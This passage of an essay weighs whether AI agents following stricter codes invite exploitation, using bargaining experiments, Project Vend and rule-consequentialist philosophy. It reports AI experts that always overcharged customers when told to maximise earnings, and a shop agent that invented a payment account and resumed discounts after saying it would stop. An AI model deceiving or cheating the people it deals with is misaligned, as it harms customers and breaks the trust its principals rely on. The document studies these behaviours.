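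Still, most of the money that players labelled AI lost went to the players labelled human. In groups where everyone was labelled human, players earned an average of 80.5p per round. In mixed groups, players labelled human earned about 7p more and those labelled AI about 8p less. So a person represented by an agent could lose money because of other people's bias, even if nobody set out to exploit the agent.

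### Haggling with a real agent

Fu and colleagues did use a real AI. In March 2026, 78 people, mostly students, bargained over 100 points with either another participant or GPT-5.4 in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. The first player proposes a split. If the second player rejects it, she makes a counteroffer. If the first player rejects that, he makes a final offer. If she rejects the final offer, both get nothing.

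Points lose value with each refusal. After one refusal, the first player's points are worth 60 per cent of their original value and the second player's 40 per cent. After two, they are worth 36 and 16 per cent. Backward induction shows what two purely selfish players would do. In the last stage, the first player could demand all 100 points, which would then be worth 36 to him. To stop him from waiting, the second player has to offer him 60 points one stage earlier, since 60 per cent of 60 is 36. She would keep 40, worth 16 to her after the delay. The first player can therefore open by offering her 16.

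People offered much more than that, even to the AI.

| | Human opponent | AI whose earnings went to nobody | AI whose earnings could be paid to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer from people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Equal splits offered, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

On average, people offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered a human, a difference worth 140 yen if the offer was accepted in the round chosen for payment. They still took far less from the AI than they could have under the theory. Each column's 130 opening offers came from only 26 people, so the exact differences are uncertain.

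The AI refused 17 to 19 per cent of the offers below 50, slightly more than the roughly 15 per cent of such offers that people refused from other people. After refusing, it offered the human 58 or 59 points on average, close to the 60 that the theory recommends. Because of the delay, these were worth only about 35 points to the human, who would have kept about 62 if the AI had accepted a typical opening offer of 38. An agent can therefore leave someone who makes a low offer worse off without threatening or deceiving anyone. But in 40 of 41 cases, the AI's counteroffer would also have left its own side with less than the offer it had just refused.

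When an AI's earnings might affect somebody's payment (last column), people accepted nearly all of the AI's low offers, but they didn't offer it more. Fu and colleagues suggest that people didn't want to hurt the person who might receive the AI's earnings. However, the instructions said only that a participant's own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and never mentioned that another participant might benefit. Some people may have accepted low offers because they thought they would get the AI's share themselves.

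Other bargaining experiments had mixed results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues studied a game in which one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. People generally treated humans and algorithms alike, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Fu and colleagues describe a repeated version of the game in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a human, but were less likely to refuse offers that favoured themselves.

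How an agent bargains also affects whether people can profit from it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that revise their estimates from new evidence. The Bayesian agents bargained aggressively and rejected many offers, while the language models were cautious and accepted offers at a high rate. Accepting a reasonable offer is often sensible, but anyone who learns that an agent accepts nearly everything has a reason to offer less next time.

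### When the agent knows more than the customer

Sometimes the agent can exploit people. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) studies credence goods, which are services such as car repairs where the customer can't tell what was needed. In the experiment, each customer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and having it solved was worth 10. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Without further rules, an expert could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Customers who didn't go to an expert got 1.6.

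The AI experts used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with instructions to maximise the expert's earnings. Without further rules, they always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, even though their instructions mentioned that real people would be affected. Human experts cheated much less. About two-thirds of customers were willing to approach a human expert, but only 44 to 50 per cent approached an AI. When experts were required to solve the problem, nearly four in five customers approached them, whether the expert was human or AI.

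| No further rules | Total earnings of four customers | Total earnings of four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| AI experts given only the instructions | 3.6 | 5.2 |

Customers had good reason to be wary of AI experts, so avoiding them wasn't just bias. The AI experts still earned more than the human ones.

Erlei then let human experts hand their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. The two most popular goals were to maximise the expert's own earnings and to maximise the expert's and customer's combined earnings. When customers could see the goal, experts who chose combined earnings won business from those whose AI maximised only their own earnings and from those who made their own decisions. Efficiency also rose, but this gain disappeared when the goal was hidden.

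Solving a big problem creates 10 in value at a cost of 6, a net gain of 4, while the cheap treatment wastes 2. An agent that maximises combined earnings will therefore solve it, and a customer who knows its goal can predict this without understanding the treatment. But the price only moves money between the two sides, so the same goal doesn't ensure a fair bill. In simulations where experts had to solve the problem, AI experts with this goal overcharged 92 per cent of the time, while those told to care only about fairness charged the honest price 98 per cent of the time.

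Being predictable can therefore help an agent's principal by attracting customers who would otherwise stay away. But the customers in Erlei's study could only accept a posted price or leave, so they had no opportunity to take advantage of an expert whose goal was to help them.

### Agents that run a shop

Customers had the opportunity to take advantage of an AI agent in Project Vend. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose what to stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. Nearly all customers worked for Anthropic. The shop lost money, and Anthropic's report on the trial gives several reasons.

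| What happened | What the shop lost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Customers talked the agent into discount codes, lower prices and some free items | The profit on those sales, and sometimes the whole price | Exploitation of its helpfulness |
| The agent priced metal cubes without checking what they cost | Money on each cube that it sold below cost | Incompetence |
| A customer offered $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15, and the agent didn't pursue it | A profit of about $85 | Incompetence |
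| The agent told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Possibly some payments | Incompetence |

One way to separate the two causes is to ask whether the shop would still have lost the money if nobody had pressed the agent for a concession. It would have lost money on the cubes, because customers only had to pay the price on offer. Anthropic says the cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's funds. Buying a cube at too low a price takes advantage of a mistake, but it doesn't depend on expecting the agent to give in.

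The discounts look much more like exploitation. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost every customer was staff, the agent agreed and said it would stop, but it was giving discounts again within days. Customers therefore learned to ignore what it said about its prices and keep asking.

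The Wall Street Journal tried a similar agent in its newsroom later that year. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, reported that her colleagues persuaded it to cut its prices to zero. It also gave away a PlayStation and ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Some of the journalists made false claims to the agent, which is harder to excuse than asking for a discount.

Neither trial shows how ordinary customers would behave. The journalists had been invited to test the agent, and Anthropic's employees knew the shop was an experiment. Many were probably curious or amused, like the people who stepped in front of a slow self-driving vehicle to see whether its operator would stop it. They also had little reason to worry about the loss, which fell on the organisations running the trial rather than on a shopkeeper they knew. The trials do show that news of a weakness can spread quickly among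 customers in the same office.

Anthropic later reported on a second phase with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although people could still talk the agents into bad decisions. Some of the original losses were therefore ordinary business mistakes that a checklist could prevent. A spending limit or a minimum price can also protect an agent's principal even if the agent doesn't recognise who is exploiting it.

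### What developers' rules reveal

Developers publish rules for their models, and anyone bargaining with an agent can read them. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to tell even white lies. It also asks Claude, when negotiating for someone, to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to treat instructions in third-party text as information, not as orders.

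When an AI agent that must be honest sells a used car, the buyer can believe what it says. The agent doesn't have to reveal the lowest price the owner would accept, but it can do so by accident. Suppose the buyer asks, "Would the owner take $8,100?" If the agent says "no" whenever that is true and otherwise declines to answer, the buyer can infer that a refusal means "yes". The agent can avoid this by declining every such question, whatever the answer.

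The rule about being considerate is harder to turn into a prediction. Whether a considerate agent always yields in the game of chicken depends on how much weight it gives the other side's interests, and Anthropic's constitution doesn't specify that weight. An agent that doesn't represent the buyer has no general duty to lower the price just because the buyer wants to pay less. A buyer who says the price would cause hardship might get a more sympathetic answer, but the rule doesn't settle whether sympathy should include a discount.

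Under the rule about third-party text, a counterpart can't make the agent accept his price simply by ordering it to. He can still give it reasons, and the customers in Project Vend needed only reasons and persistence. The rule therefore protects an agent only if the agent can also reject bad arguments.

Published rules are also an imperfect guide to what an agent will do, because its behaviour can depend on its principal's instructions, which a counterpart usually can't see. The experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much these instructions can matter. The same model cheated customers when told to maximise the expert's earnings and mostly treated them honestly when told to care about fairness. The experiments used older models and predate the 2026 constitution, so they don't test how well current models follow it.

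A buyer may learn more by dealing with the agent. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 opened by offering exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. People couldn't have learned this from any published rule, but anyone who played a few rounds could have noticed it. Knowing a human negotiator's habits is useful mainly to the people who deal with her. But if thousands of sellers use the same model with similar instructions, a buyer who discovers its habits with one seller can use them against the rest.

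## Should machines follow a stricter code if people will exploit it?

A developer who finds buyers exploiting its agents could loosen the agents' code, for example by letting them bluff as human negotiators do. That would help only if strictness had caused the losses. The agent running the shop in Project Vend gave away discounts because it kept agreeing to requests, and permission to lie wouldn't have made it refuse. People often call a code strict when they mean that it has some other property, and some of those properties are much easier to exploit than strictness.

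### Four properties of a code

As before, a code is strict if it forbids more, or excuses less, than the rules people live by. It is impartial to the extent that an agent following it gives strangers' interests the same weight as its principal's. It is predictable if outsiders can tell in advance what the agent will do. It demands unconditional concession if the agent must give way whenever someone asks or presses, however that person has behaved.

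An agent that never lies follows a strict code and is predictable in that respect, but it can still turn down a bad price. A shop that charges everyone the price on the label is also strict, because it forbids haggling even though most people think haggling is acceptable. Any customer can predict what they will pay, but nobody gains by pleading with the cashier. People can also give way without following a strict code. A landlord who hates arguments may have few principles and still lower the rent for any tenant who complains long enough.

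Suppose an agent has to take $500 off the price of a car for anyone who gives a plausible account of hardship, even if that makes the price a bad one. This rule becomes much more expensive when it's predictable. Few buyers who can afford the car will think of pleading hardship if they don't know about the rule, but once the developer publishes it, any buyer can use it to get the discount.

Impartiality is harder to classify. Suppose a buyer says that paying the last $500 would leave him unable to pay his rent. If that is true, the money would probably do him more good than it would do the owner, and an agent that weighs both sides equally should let him keep it. He may have counted on this, and the owner loses money, so the case fits the broad definition of exploitation, even though it is also the result that whoever wrote the rule wanted.

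Losses exceed what the rule was meant to allow if the buyer can misstate his interests, for example by claiming to need money for rent he has already paid. The same happens if the rule ignores how his interests arose. A pedestrian in front of a car has a real interest in not being hit, even if he stepped out to make it stop. An impartial agent that checked people's claims and considered their conduct could concede more than a human agent would without conceding to everyone.

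### The argument against unconditional concession

Rule consequentialism holds that the right rules are those whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Its best-known recent version comes from the philosopher Brad Hooker's book *Ideal Code, Real World*. Driver (2002), in a review with the same title, gives Hooker's principle that an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results when internalised by the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation. An act consequentialist instead judges each act by its own results, and so would approve of a lie that did slightly more good than the truth.

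A rule-consequentialist case against machines that always give way has four premises.

1. We should judge a code by the results of its acceptance.
2. Those results include the reactions of people whom the code doesn't bind.
3. People take more from a machine when they can predict that it will concede unconditionally.
4. The losses from this are greater than the good that the code does.

If all four are true, a code of always giving way isn't the best one for machines. This conclusion doesn't apply to strict codes in general, because an agent can be strict without giving way.

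Some philosophers reject the first premise because they think lying is wrong in itself, however much dishonest people gain from an honest agent. Hooker's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), describes the related objection that the theory makes familiar moral rules depend on facts about human nature and circumstances, whereas some of those rules seem to hold whatever the facts are. Hooker's main defence is that the theory supports rules people already find convincing and gives them a single impartial justification. A developer could treat honesty as fixed and judge only its rules about concessions by their results, without settling this dispute.

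It is less clear that machines should have a code of their own. Hooker and Fletcher (2008) explain in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* that Hooker assumes the basic moral rules are the same for every group, except future generations with natures altered by genetic engineering or some other technology. He was thinking of people, but machines differ from us more than any such generation is likely to.

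Children have to be taught a moral code in every generation, whereas a developer can train one model and copy it into a million agents. Children start out strongly partial to themselves and a few others, and training them to be more impartial takes time and effort. Hooker counts that time and effort against a code, which limits how demanding a good code can be. In the encyclopedia's example, a simple code is worth *n* and a demanding one *n* + 5, but teaching them subtracts 1 and 7. The simple code therefore comes out ahead, at *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. If the developer could teach either code for a subtraction of 1, the demanding code would come out ahead, at *n* + 4 to *n* − 1.

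If we ignore how other people react, the theory seems to favour a stricter and more impartial code for machines than for humans. Whether that conclusion holds depends largely on whether those reactions should count.

### The pacifism objection

Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* recounts the philosopher Derek Parfit's objection to theories that judge a rule only by what would happen if everyone followed it. If everyone followed a rule against all violence, the world would be peaceful and the rule would seem excellent. But in the actual world some people are violent, and anyone who kept the rule would be unable to defend himself or protect others.

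The obvious repair is a conditional rule, such as being peaceful unless somebody else is violent first, and then defending yourself and others. If everyone complies, nobody is ever violent first, so this rule does exactly as well as pacifism. So does a rule to be peaceful until anybody turns violent and then kill as many people as you can. We therefore can't choose among these rules by looking only at what happens when everyone complies.

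Codes for driverless cars raise the same difficulty. One car might always yield, another might take its turn but brake for anyone in its way, and a third might ram people who go out of turn. If everybody respected the right of way, the three would do equally well. A developer can tell which code is best only by considering streets where some people go out of turn.

Hooker deals with this by supposing that about 90 per cent of people accept the code. The rest include people who learned a slightly different code, people who know the rules but don't care enough to follow them, and psychopaths. The figure is a compromise, high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone and low enough that the code needs rules for dealing with those who reject it.

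You might object that people's readiness to cheat a machine shouldn't count against an otherwise good code, because that would let bad behaviour shape morality. Hooker himself reasons this way in another context. When he compares a sexist society's rules with better ones, he doesn't count how hard it would be to persuade people to give up their sexism, because an unjustified belief shouldn't be protected just because people already hold it.

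The two cases differ because counting the burden of changing sexists' minds would help to preserve the sexist rules, while counting exploiters' behaviour can lead to rules against exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also states that taking account of people who reject the code doesn't condone their rejecting it. The second premise therefore seems sound. It only requires a developer to consider exploiters when choosing a code, and gives exploiters no right to what they take.

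The figure of 90 per cent is harder to defend. Michael Ridge, another philosopher, proposed averaging a code's results over every level of acceptance instead. Hooker and Fletcher reply that one extraordinary result could then decide which code wins. In their example, a code scores 323 if everybody accepts it and −10 if half or almost none do, so its average of 101 beats a code that scores 100 at all three levels. An always-yield policy could win in the same misleading way if it worked very well where nobody took advantage of it and badly everywhere else.

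Podgorski thinks all such repairs share a deeper problem, because they judge what a person should do by imagining worlds that the person can't bring about. In one example, a device does enormous good if everyone does a jumping jack at noon, and another causes disaster if only some people do. Someone who jumps because it would be wonderful if everyone did will help set off the disaster if others don't join in.

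This objection is weaker against a developer than against an individual. A company can decide how its whole fleet behaves and then observe how people respond, so it doesn't have to imagine that 90 per cent of them accept a code. But it can't decide how its competitors' machines behave. If every other company's cars always yielded, pedestrians might assume that its cars did too.

### Will people take more?

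The third premise rests mostly on the small experiments described earlier, in which drivers kept bullying a car that always backed off, and students broke more agreements with an always-cooperative agent than with a fair one.

However, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* cites experiments with repeated games in which players who always cooperated kept cooperation stable, even among more self-interested people. In some mathematical models, a small fraction of agents that always cooperate is also enough to sustain cooperation in a population. This result depends on the models' assumptions about how people adapt, such as how strongly they copy whoever is doing best.

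These findings are consistent if generosity works partly by example. In a group that keeps meeting, a few reliable cooperators may reassure people who would cooperate if they thought others would. A pedestrian facing a whole fleet of yielding cars learns instead that he can take advantage of each one and need never see it again. It is therefore more plausible that people will exploit a stricter code in a fleet that serves strangers than in a few agents working in a team.

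People will exploit a stricter code if it requires the machine to concede, but this isn't true of strict codes in general. In the earlier used-car example, the agent's honesty didn't get the buyer a lower price as long as the agent declined to discuss the owner's limit.

### What strictness is worth

Much of the benefit of a strict code is that people can rely on what others will do. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, imagines people who try to make every moral decision by working out which act would do the most good. They would often lack the information they needed, and their estimates would be biased towards themselves. Everyone would know this about everyone else, so nobody could count on a promise, and people would spend much of their attention and resources protecting themselves.

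If an agent lied whenever a lie seemed worthwhile, buyers would have to check everything it said about a car, including the parts that were true. An honest seller would suffer too, because buyers would pay less for a car whose history they couldn't trust.

Hooker also warns against rules with many exceptions, since people who would gain from an exception tend to convince themselves that it applies. With a machine, the people dealing with it have that temptation. If an agent may lower its price only for hardship, buyers have a reason to claim hardship. And although a developer can easily install a complicated code, customers still have to understand it before they can rely on it.

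A simple sum shows how these benefits compare with the losses from exploitation. Let *h* be the average harm that a strict code prevents in each encounter, compared with a looser one. Let *s* be the share of encounters in which somebody exploits the strict code, and *d* the average loss when they do. The strict code is better as long as

*h* > *s* × *d*.

Suppose it prevents $2 of harm per encounter, and each act of exploitation costs $40. These are the results for 1,000 encounters:

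| Share of encounters exploited | Harm prevented | Loss from exploitation | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $400 | gain $1,600 |
| 5% | $2,000 | $2,000 | break even |
| 20% | $2,000 | $8,000 | lose $6,000 |

The same code can become a bad one as more people learn to exploit it. If people exploit 1 per cent of encounters at first and that share doubles every six months, the losses overtake the benefits after about 14 months. But *s* can't be more than 1, so if *d* is smaller than *h*, the strict code is better even if everyone exploits it.

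The result depends a lot on whose losses are counted in *d*. Rule consequentialists count everyone's welfare, including the exploiter's. If a buyer talks an agent out of $40, the agent's owner loses $40 and the buyer gains $40, so total welfare hardly changes unless one of them needs the money more. In the earlier game of chicken, the loss from pressing is 50 points if you count only the machine's side but 20 if you count both.

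The fourth premise therefore holds only if exploitation destroys value as well as moving it. Exploitation can destroy value by wasting time on haggling or by leading people to stop using considerate agents. It can also spread. Suppose a firm loses $40 to one customer in five and raises all its prices by $8 to make up for it. The other four customers each pay $8 more, and the pushy one is still $32 better off. This only transfers money, but the money goes from people who behaved well to someone who didn't, which gives the other four a reason to start pleading too.

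The sum also evaluates a code as a whole, although its rules can be changed separately. If honesty prevents the $2 of harm and a discount rule causes the $40 losses, the developer can keep the honesty requirement and rewrite the discount rule. A strict code may therefore pass the test without being the best one available. It is most useful to compare a strict code that requires unconditional concessions with an equally strict one that doesn't.

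### When machines never lapse

Human codes have some unplanned protection against exploitation because people don't always follow them. By the earlier threshold formula, even slight doubt about whether a driver will brake can keep pedestrians on the kerb, so careful drivers get their turn partly because some others don't brake reliably.

A company can install the same rule in every car and correct the cars that break it. As compliance approaches 100 per cent, pedestrians are no longer uncertain about whether a car will yield. Podgorski gives the comic example of the rule "if you play an instrument, play the oboe", which has dire results only when very many people follow it. Always yielding does less harm, since near-perfect braking saves lives, but it too has a side effect that appears only when almost everyone complies.

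Hooker's 90 per cent describes a single population, so it can't represent this situation, which needs separate figures for machines and people. Perhaps 99.999 per cent of the machines follow their code, while 95 per cent of people in one city and 60 per cent in another choose not to exploit it. If more machines followed the code, more people could choose to exploit it.

The second figure isn't enough either, because the value of a code depends on what the people who reject it do instead, a point the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Holly Smith. If 5 per cent of pedestrians step out early, passengers lose some seconds, but if the same share trapped passengers in their cars, the company would have to change its code or stop running the service.

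Agents built on language models are less reliable than a good braking system, but their lapses don't necessarily deter people from exploiting them. A pedestrian who steps out in front of an inattentive driver may get hurt, whereas an agent's lapse gets the buyer a discount. If an agent refuses to lower its price nine times out of ten, and each request is independent of the last, a buyer who asks 22 times has about a 90 per cent chance of getting a lower price.

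Uncertainty deters the buyer only if he can lose something by asking. An agent could warn that it may end the negotiation if a buyer keeps repeating a request, and then sometimes do so. This is strictly honest and, unlike a car that occasionally doesn't brake, puts nobody in danger. The owner would lose some sales, including some to people who repeated a request only because they were confused.

### Alternatives to giving way every time

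A conditional rule lets a machine concede to people who behave reasonably and stop conceding to those who don't. Hooker and Fletcher's distinction between two kinds of rules helps show where this is suitable. Some rules, such as the one against killing innocent people, apply however badly others behave, while others may lapse if people don't do their part. Letting others merge is the second kind of rule, so a car can stop doing it for people who have exploited it, though it must still brake to avoid hitting them because avoiding collisions is the first kind.

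Honesty probably belongs with the first kind. An agent that lied only to liars would have to identify them, and it would sometimes be wrong. Honest buyers who heard about it would wonder whether it had mistaken them for liars. Refusing to deal with liars protects the owner about as well as lying to them, and everyone else can still trust what the agent says.

Conditional rules don't have to spell out every situation. Ridge worried that a code chosen for a society where 90 per cent of people accept it would go wrong where only 60 per cent do. A code could include a separate instruction for each level of acceptance, but people would find it almost impossible to learn. Hooker and Fletcher reply that a general rule to do good for others already requires different acts in different societies. Similarly, "take your turn, but brake if you must" works whether the people on a street are polite or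 rude, and the car doesn't have to estimate how many are rude.

Their rule about doing good also limits how much a person has to sacrifice in total. An owner could limit an agent's generosity in the same way, with a monthly budget for hardship discounts. If the agent handles 1,000 buyers a month and its strict code prevents $2 of harm per encounter, the benefit is $2,000, so a $500 budget keeps the loss below the benefit however many people plead. But the most persistent buyers might use up the money before someone in real difficulty asked, so the agent would also need some way to check claims.

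Agents could use reputation to apply conditional rules beyond a single encounter. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* describes models in which agents that cooperate with people in good standing can produce large-scale cooperation. Agents would have to share records to do this, so a false accusation could follow an innocent buyer from one seller to the next.

No conditional rule can remove the exploiter's advantage if refusing him would injure him. Hooker's code includes a rule to prevent disaster, which overrides other rules when far more is at stake. A car following that code would have to brake for a man even if he had stepped in front of it every day for a month, so he could rely on it to stop.

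Another option is to let an agent be more loyal to its principal. Hooker's argument for partiality, that impartiality is hard to teach, gives an agent little excuse for favouring anyone, since a developer could train it to weigh everyone equally. A better argument is that the principal is human, and people selling their homes would probably avoid an agent that cared as much about the buyer as about them. If they chose a ruthless agent instead, the considerate code would not protect anyone.

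However, greater loyalty works as a defence mainly while the other side is still undecided. In the chicken example, a more loyal agent will press against someone who is about to yield, but it still yields to someone who has already pressed.

A third possibility is to leave the machine's code alone and act against the people who exploit it. Hooker's code includes rules about punishment, partly for deterrence, because teaching never succeeds with everyone. Punishing exploiters works best where exploitation leaves a record. An online marketplace could use saved messages as evidence to ban buyers who had invented a hardship. On the road, enforcement may require watching many people who have done nothing wrong, as the earlier discussion of fines and cameras showed.

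Society could also accept some of the losses as fair. Pedestrians who reclaim a right of way they already had aren't exploiting anyone, and even where the law gives cars priority, the law may need changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which fairness consists in following practices that promote general welfare. On that view, an existing right of way must be justified by its effect on general welfare, like any other rule.

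In the earlier examples, a pedestrian who steps out saves ten seconds and delays the car by five. If the car carries one passenger, the two people save five seconds overall. If it carries three, the group loses five seconds, and if it is a bus with 40 people on board, the group loses more than three minutes. A city could therefore sensibly let people cross freely in front of taxis on a shopping street while still protecting its bus routes.

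The case for accepting losses is weaker in bargaining, because an agent that always gives way benefits whoever presses hardest, and that person isn't necessarily the one who needs the money most. A customer who gets a discount from a large company may need the money more than its shareholders do. But the same agent might be selling a pensioner's car to a dealer who buys hundreds a year and knows how to get a lower price.

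### Should machines adapt to people, or people to machines?

Philosophers have considered a similar choice for roads that automated and human-driven cars share. Automated cars keep to the rules more strictly than people do, and other drivers misjudge what they will do and run into them. The usual proposal is to make automated cars drive more like people. Some philosophers reply that neither side should copy the other's illegal or immoral habits. Speeding, for instance, exposes others to risks that nobody has a right to impose, so a company shouldn't programme its cars to speed just because many drivers do.

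This gives a way to judge Waymo's more assertive style. Setting off promptly on its turn copies a harmless human habit and may make the car harder to exploit. Rolling through a stop sign would also make the car harder to hold up, but that habit endangers people who never exploited the car.

People could instead be made to behave more like the machines. Speed limiters would make human drivers keep to the limit, as automated cars do. Alcohol locks, which stop a drunk driver from starting the car, would make drivers more consistently alert. Drivers may object that such devices take away their freedom to decide whether to obey the law. The reply is that they never had a legal or moral freedom to endanger others. If automated cars turn out to be much safer, people who still drive themselves may also have a duty to take extra precautions.

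That reasoning only partly applies to exploitation. Pulling out in front of a robotaxi can be dangerous, especially to whoever is behind it, and then the case for restricting drivers is the same as for speeding. But exploitation is often only rude. Going first at a stop sign delays the robotaxi's passengers by a few seconds, which would hardly justify a device that controls somebody's car. No comparable device exists for pedestrians, or for buyers who exaggerate their troubles.

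A person could also take over the decisions that a machine handles badly, though this is reasonable only if the person can do what the role requires. A passenger who is reading can't be expected to take control half a second before a crash. But someone selling a used car through an agent can easily decide by tomorrow whether to believe a buyer's story about his rent, so the agent could leave such decisions to her.

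All of these approaches have drawbacks. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), every strategy proposed for coordinating automated vehicles with other road users has harmed some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability. Passing requests to the owner takes time she may have hoped to save by using an agent, but it lets her be generous to a buyer who needs help without promising a discount to everyone who asks.
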